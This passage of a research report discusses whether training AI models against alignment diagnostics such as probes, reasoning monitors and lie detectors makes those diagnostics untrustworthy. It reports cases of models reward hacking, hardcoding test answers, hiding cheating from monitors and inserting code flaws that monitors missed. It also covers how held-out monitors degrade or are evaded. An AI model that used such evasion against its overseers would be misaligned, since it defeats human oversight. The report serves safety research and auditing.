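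Selection comes closest to training when a developer fixes whatever the test found and tries again. Some fixes remove a fault and others only hide it. If the fixes leave 10 per cent of models aligned, all of which pass, and raise the share of all models that are misaligned but pass to $q$, the aligned share among passing models is $0.1/(0.1+q)$. That is 25 per cent when $q$ is 0.3, and 10 per cent when $q$ reaches 0.9.

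Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party training run assessments* describes how developers of large models respond when they see reward hacking or worrying reasoning partway through training. They may repair a reward, add new data or return to an earlier version of the model. Each response can be reasonable, but Apollo, which tests models for deception, regards the repeated cycle of checking and fixing as an optimisation process. A developer who keeps responding to worrying reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning is doing something close to penalising the worrying reasoning directly.

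Information about the test can also leak through the data. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes an audio project in which each row was a pair of performances. No pair appeared in both the training and held-out rows, but a single performance could appear in both as part of different pairs. Meiklejohn therefore defines a held-out set as a promise that the evidence did not help to choose the model, its thresholds or the claim it is supposed to confirm.

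### Proxies already in the training objective

A published reply to MacDermott objects that all models are already trained on proxies for alignment, such as human ratings of helpfulness, because very few things have exactly zero correlation with alignment. Leaving one more proxy out of training therefore doesn't preserve a pure measure, and including it may do some good. According to the reply, developers should compare whole training methods, each with its own share of aligned models and its own likelihood ratio.

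In MacDermott's example, selection ends with odds of $9\times\frac19$, or 1, that the model is aligned. A method that made the test worthless but produced aligned models 60 per cent of the time would end with odds of 1.5. The reply suggests that this could happen if a model's values form early and then persist. A weak model that can't yet deceive anyone might become honest through training on a test that a stronger model would fake. The reply includes no experiment showing that values form this way.

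Selecting models with a test can also reduce the share that are aligned. Suppose a test favours models that admit few mistakes. Honest models admit theirs, so perhaps 50 per cent of aligned models pass, compared with 90 per cent of misaligned ones. Keeping only the models that pass would then lower the aligned share from 10 to about 6 per cent.

Cost is a further objection. With MacDermott's original numbers, only 18 per cent of models pass, so a developer has to train five or six to get one that does. If each training run cost $10 billion, as in the reply's example, few organisations would discard many models. The reply recommends using good tests on cheap trial runs to learn which training ideas work, then using the best idea for the expensive run. This is sensible, but the developer has then used those tests to choose the method, so the final model needs a different test.

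### The dispute over internal signals

Researchers argue most about this when the test reads a model's activations. Such a test might catch a model that behaves well only because it has detected signs of being watched, so it would matter if the test stopped working. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on its methods or on the tools for analysing them. Mowshowitz called training on those tools "the Most Forbidden Technique" and argued that it would teach the model to defeat them. Wehner and Fritz cite this warning as a reason to check whether probes still work after training.

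*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes similar warnings from Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky and agrees with both about language models. Byrnes allows one possible exception, based on the human brain. On his account, rewards change what a person wants but don't directly change what they believe, so a signal that reads beliefs doesn't immediately corrupt them. Language models have no such separation. Byrnes later added that even a system with this separation could stumble on a deception that the signal doesn't detect and then learn to repeat it.

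*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the danger of training against a detector to natural selection. Suppose each round of capability training creates ten new bad behaviours, and training against the detector removes the eight it can detect. After ten rounds the detector finds nothing, but 20 bad behaviours remain. Fewer would remain if training against the detector improved the model more generally and so removed some hidden behaviours too.

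Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends research on these methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training rewards some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on outputs and forbid those based on activations. Activations might also show whether a model did something for the right reasons, which its behaviour may not reveal. Nanda doesn't know whether using these methods on leading models would be good overall. He also questions how much there is to lose, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector.

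Experience with reward models, an example from the discussion under Nanda's post, supports Prasad and colleagues' method, which reads a frozen copy, better than it supports probing the model that is changing. Many reward models are a language model with a simple readout on the last layer, much like a probe, and developers have trained on them without obviously ruining interpretability. But a reward model is normally a separate network from the policy, so the policy can influence the reward model's activations only through text.

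Nanda worries more about refitted probes than frozen ones. He expects refitting to make the training more effective, but also to leave a model whose representations nobody can probe. The experiments on harmful answers support the first expectation but give some evidence against the second, since new linear probes still worked after training, though more training might have changed that.

The safety researcher Bronson Schoen replied that the central requirement is a held-out detector. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, they have no deeper level to check, and the model may just be hiding those signs. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes hiding, which in his view puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda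 answered that many tools use activations, and that others might still work if linear probes failed.

### What reinforcement learning changes

How a probe affects training determines which kind of hiding is most likely. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues showed that standard reinforcement learning puts no direct pressure on the activations. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probe's reading on an output $y$, the average update is

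$$\mathbb E\bigl[(r(y)-\lambda\,p_\theta(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\lambda$ the size of the penalty and $\pi_\theta$ the model. The exact gradient of the average reward has another term, $-\lambda\,\mathbb E[\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)]$, which lowers the reading while leaving the text alone. Reinforcement learning omits this term, and putting the probe into the loss includes it.

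Under reinforcement learning, a model evades a probe mainly by changing what it writes. Taufeeque and colleagues saw models present a cheat as good engineering or bury it in irrelevant text. When the detector penalty and the KL penalty were both large enough, all four models they studied learned to solve the problems honestly.

Activations can still change as a side effect. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that rewarded models for harmful text that avoided a probe. When Gupta and Jenner ran the same text through the original and trained models, about 30 per cent of the evasion remained, so that part must have come from changes in the activations. But the models had no honest way to earn the reward, so the experiment favoured evasion more strongly than most training would.

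According to the review, training on probes is safer than training on written reasoning. Developers can keep some probes out of training or fit new ones afterwards, but if a model stops writing its plans down, no monitor of the reasoning will find them. People can also read the reasoning directly, but they need tools to interpret activations.

### Several signals at once

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should probably train on some proxies, perhaps many, as long as the proxies are strong and varied. Its best evidence is an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting monitors. The model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws when a monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the flaws were harmless when a monitor saw the reasoning. When training used both monitors, reasoning no longer helped the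 model succeed. But a second monitor adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first.

The essay also cites Josh Levy's criticism of the experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model learned to hide its cheating. Their monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could avoid detection just by not mentioning the cheat. If the monitor had had access to both, honest work might have been easier than hiding. This is plausible, but a comment on an existing experiment can't establish it.

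The essay suggests two alternatives to penalising misbehaviour that a monitor finds. Developers can repair the task that rewarded the behaviour, or they can turn the finding into a general principle and train the model to reason from it. According to the essay, both should cause less hiding than a penalty would.

The essay considers training on every available signal, if the signals are varied enough. This might produce the best model, but nobody would then have a good way to tell whether it had. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's stricter rule, under which developers keep at least one test out of training and "don't train on anything remotely similar to it either". If the aim is to know whether a model can be trusted, Kokotajlo and Schoen have the better argument, even though keeping one signal back may make training somewhat less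 effective.

### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases in this report. "Pattern in its errors" means that some recognisable kind of output reliably got a better score than it deserved.

| Signal | Role in training | Pattern in its errors | Updated as the model changed | Reward for the property itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal style counts | Entire reward | Yes, length | No | None | Accuracy fell from 50 to 7% |
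| Brier score alone | Entire reward | Yes, giving up | Fixed formula | None | Perfect calibration, zero accuracy |
| Brier score with correctness | Part of reward | None known | Fixed formula | Yes | Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, with little loss of accuracy |
| Majority vote | Entire reward | Weak at first, stronger later | Yes | None | Early gains, often followed by collapse |
| Countdown probe | Entire reward | Probably, orderly prose | No | None | Right answers fell from 55 to 24% |
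| Probes for false claims | Main reward | Yes, withdrawing true claims | No, read a frozen copy | None | 58% fewer false claims, with monitoring |
| Frozen harm probes | Inside the loss | Yes, all scores shifted | No | None | Modest fall in harmful help |
| Refitted harm probes | Inside the loss | Less | Yes | None | Large fall in harmful help, many broken answers |
| Lie detectors | Labels for the reward | Yes, lies of the kind they missed | No | Yes, but missed lies earned more | 93% lies with a weak detector, 8% with a strong one |
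| Deception probe or judge for code | Penalty | Yes | No | Yes, but cheats earned as much | Most runs ended in cheating |
| Code detector trained on 133,000 attempts | Strong penalty | Little sign of one | No | Yes, but cheats earned as much | Cheating fell to 1–5% of passing answers |
| Google's penalty on reasoning | Accidental penalty | Yes, silence | Not published | Not published | Silent share of hacks rose from 11 to 36% |
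| One-step image attack | Source of training images | Yes, too few kinds of change | Yes | Only on attacked images | 95% accuracy under that attack, zero under a stronger one |
| Certified radius | Part of the loss | None in the bound | Not needed | Yes | Larger valid radii, accuracy fell from 69 to 65% |

These experiments used different models and tasks, so the table can't isolate causes. Three comparisons come close to doing so: the Brier score with and without a reward for correctness, frozen and refitted harm probes, and weak and strong lie detectors. In each, one change to the training made a very large difference.

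In almost every failure, the errors follow a pattern, but researchers often recognised it only after the model had exploited it. The errors of the probes for false claims also followed a pattern, and those probes were still useful. A developer would need to look for such patterns before training.

Updating a signal helps when the update brings in outside information. Each refit trained the harm probes on answers that people had already labelled. Majority votes also change with the model, but they contain only the model's own answers. The one-step attack used true labels, but it searched too few kinds of change to find the network's mistakes.

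Rewarding the property directly worked well with the Brier score but protected the coding models much less, because a successful cheat earned the same reward as an honest solution.

Similar experiments can produce conflicting results. The review of internal signals describes *Steering RL Training*, in which a model solved programming problems and could interfere with its own evaluation. A penalty from a probe that was about 80 per cent accurate eliminated cheating in every run, though a few runs showed signs of evasion. In Wong and colleagues' similar task, most runs with a probe penalty ended in cheating. A developer therefore can't rely on a published success from an experiment with roughly the same design.

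### What separates a pass from a certificate

In Bayes' rule, let $A$ now stand for having any property of interest and $M$ for lacking it. A certificate makes $P(T\mid M)$ zero regardless of how the model was produced. The smoothing bound does this, apart from a small sampling error. For any other diagnostic, $P(T\mid M)$ depends on the training, and someone has to estimate it.

One way to estimate $P(T\mid M)$ is to apply the same training process to models known to lack the property and count how many pass. If none of 30 such models passes, the 95 per cent upper limit on $P(T\mid M)$ is $1-0.05^{1/30}$, or about 10 per cent. This is useful evidence but far from proof, and the deliberately flawed models may differ from a model that acquired the flaw naturally.

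### When the signal or a close relative was in training

If developers trained on the signal itself, they should expect a good reading whether or not the model gained the property. A related signal can lose its value too, as Wong and colleagues found with judges they had kept out of training. It is hard to tell in advance which signals are closely related.

*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports an experiment in which researchers at Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could pass by hardcoding the expected answer to a visible test. One monitor supplied a penalty while the researchers observed the others. The monitors were a weaker and a stronger language model, each used in two versions, and two probes that read the text through a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B.

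Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors worse at separating cheating from honest work, and training against the weaker language model seemed to harm the probes. Training against the stronger language model made most other monitors better. The researchers couldn't have predicted even whether training against a probe would improve or worsen the language-model monitors, or the reverse. They used one model and one task, with few repetitions, so the individual effects are uncertain.

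In one run against the weaker language-model monitor, Qwen3-8B learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect. These claims didn't make the stronger monitor rate cheating as honest. But Qwen3-8B also made them when its code was correct, so the stronger monitor rated honest answers as more suspicious too, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.81.

These results weaken the case that probes can safely be used as a training signal without damaging monitors of written reasoning. The review that makes this case recommends more caution if the two kinds of monitor turn out to be closely related.

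To restore some confidence, developers need a diagnostic that uses different evidence, and measurements showing that it still works on the trained model. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* also proposes testing a version of the model saved before any training on interpretability signals, and publishing it alongside the new one. This gives outsiders an uncorrupted comparison, but a good result for the old version can't rule out problems that began later.

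Developers should disclose every signal that affected a reward, a loss, or the choice of data or version, even by accident. They should also describe what the held-out diagnostics share with those signals, such as training data, underlying models or instructions.

### When imitation is easier than the property

Samples from the starting model give a rough idea of whether training will favour the property or an imitation of it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 sampled answers pass because they have the property and 6 pass by imitation. Under the KL-regularised objective from the first section, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so about 91 per cent of passing answers would still be genuine after training. If imitation receives $3\beta$ more reward, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, its odds relative to genuine answers rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and about a third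 of passing answers would be genuine.

The estimate covers only the kinds of imitation that turn up in the sample, and training may find others.

The best evidence here comes from cases where the property or its signature appears without the other, such as well-written Countdown solutions with wrong equations. For honesty, these would be lies told in a frank tone and truths told in an evasive one. If the diagnostic still tracks the property in such cases, and the trained model also does well on an independent measure, the model is less likely to have passed by imitating the signature. Evidence that honest attempts often succeed also helps, since the review suggests that training on probes works best when an honest approach is easy to find.

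Developers should publish these tests with the success rate of honest attempts before training, the penalty size, and the KL weight. They should also report the ways they found to game the diagnostic and how they blocked them.

### When validity checks stop before training

A diagnostic can become unreliable even if nobody trains on it. Taufeeque and colleagues used general deception probes on models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning with no probe penalty. The probes' AUROC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models had come to represent this kind of cheating as honest, and endorsed it more often when asked. A new probe trained on examples from the same task still detected the cheating perfectly.

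So even when a diagnostic is kept out of training, someone has to label a sample of the trained model's outputs by other means and measure the diagnostic again on that sample.

The Aether researchers separate two possible results of such a check. A monitor is degraded if it no longer distinguishes bad outputs from good ones. It is evaded if bad outputs score below the old threshold, even if they still score higher than good ones. Suppose cheating used to score about 0.95 and now scores about 0.45, while honest work stays near 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would miss most of the cheating, but a threshold of 0.3 would catch it. Evasion was more common than degradation in their experiments, so new thresholds could make many held-out monitors useful again.

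Researchers have found that monitors tend to degrade gradually, so checking a few times during training could catch the problem early. But a developer who changes the training after each check is starting to optimise against the monitor. The developer would reduce this problem by using one held-out diagnostic during training and keeping another for a single check at the end.

A report of a pass should give the diagnostic's error rates before and after training, the source of the labels, and the date the developer set the threshold. If the developer chose the threshold after seeing the results, a fresh sample should confirm it.

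### When no independent measure exists

All the remedies so far need another way to check whether the model has the property. Researchers can check an equation or run a hidden test, but they have no comparable check for whether a capable model is concealing its goals. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, states that without effective lie detection, developers who rely on alignment tests must trust that models can't game the tests.

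Partial substitutes exist. Researchers can test a diagnostic on models with goals they planted themselves, or on easier tasks where they know the truth. They can check whether several diagnostics that rely on different evidence agree. They can sometimes prove a narrower property, such as robustness to small image changes. Each of these requires a further assumption, such as that planted goals resemble natural ones, that easy tasks resemble hard ones, or that the diagnostics don't share a blind spot.

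The developer should report such a pass as a failure to find a problem, and say how large a problem the search could have found. The developer should also name the assumption that connects the evidence to the property. Until someone can test that assumption, the safest course is to restrict what the model may do, so that little depends on the pass being right.

### Records that outsiders can check

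Most of these disclosures concern a model's history, which nobody can recover from the finished version. Apollo proposes that outside assessors examine that history by testing intermediate versions of the model, inspecting the training data and rewards, and reviewing a log of the developer's decisions.

Intermediate versions matter because a model may show a bad tendency before it learns to conceal it. Apollo's author thinks it more likely than not that deliberate scheming, if it arises, would be detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect in the final model. This is a personal estimate, and Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it intends to carry out these assessments itself. The argument about repeated fixes applies to any diagnostic that influenced a developer's choices, whether or not scheming arises.

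The decision log would probably be the easiest of these to share. It would record what the developer saw before each change of course and what they did about it. An assessor could then count how often a diagnostic had failed before it passed, and see whether each fix addressed the cause or only the warning sign. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this indirect pressure is acceptable.

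Training data and rewards are more commercially sensitive. Apollo suggests that assessors work on the developer's own computers and start with old training runs, or with the data used between two versions that behave differently. Developers could also start now by running outsiders' tests on their intermediate versions and returning the results.

The records should also identify exactly what passed. For example, the trained model and its monitoring together produced the 58 per cent fall in false claims. Goodfire reports a fall of 31 per cent without the inserted corrections.
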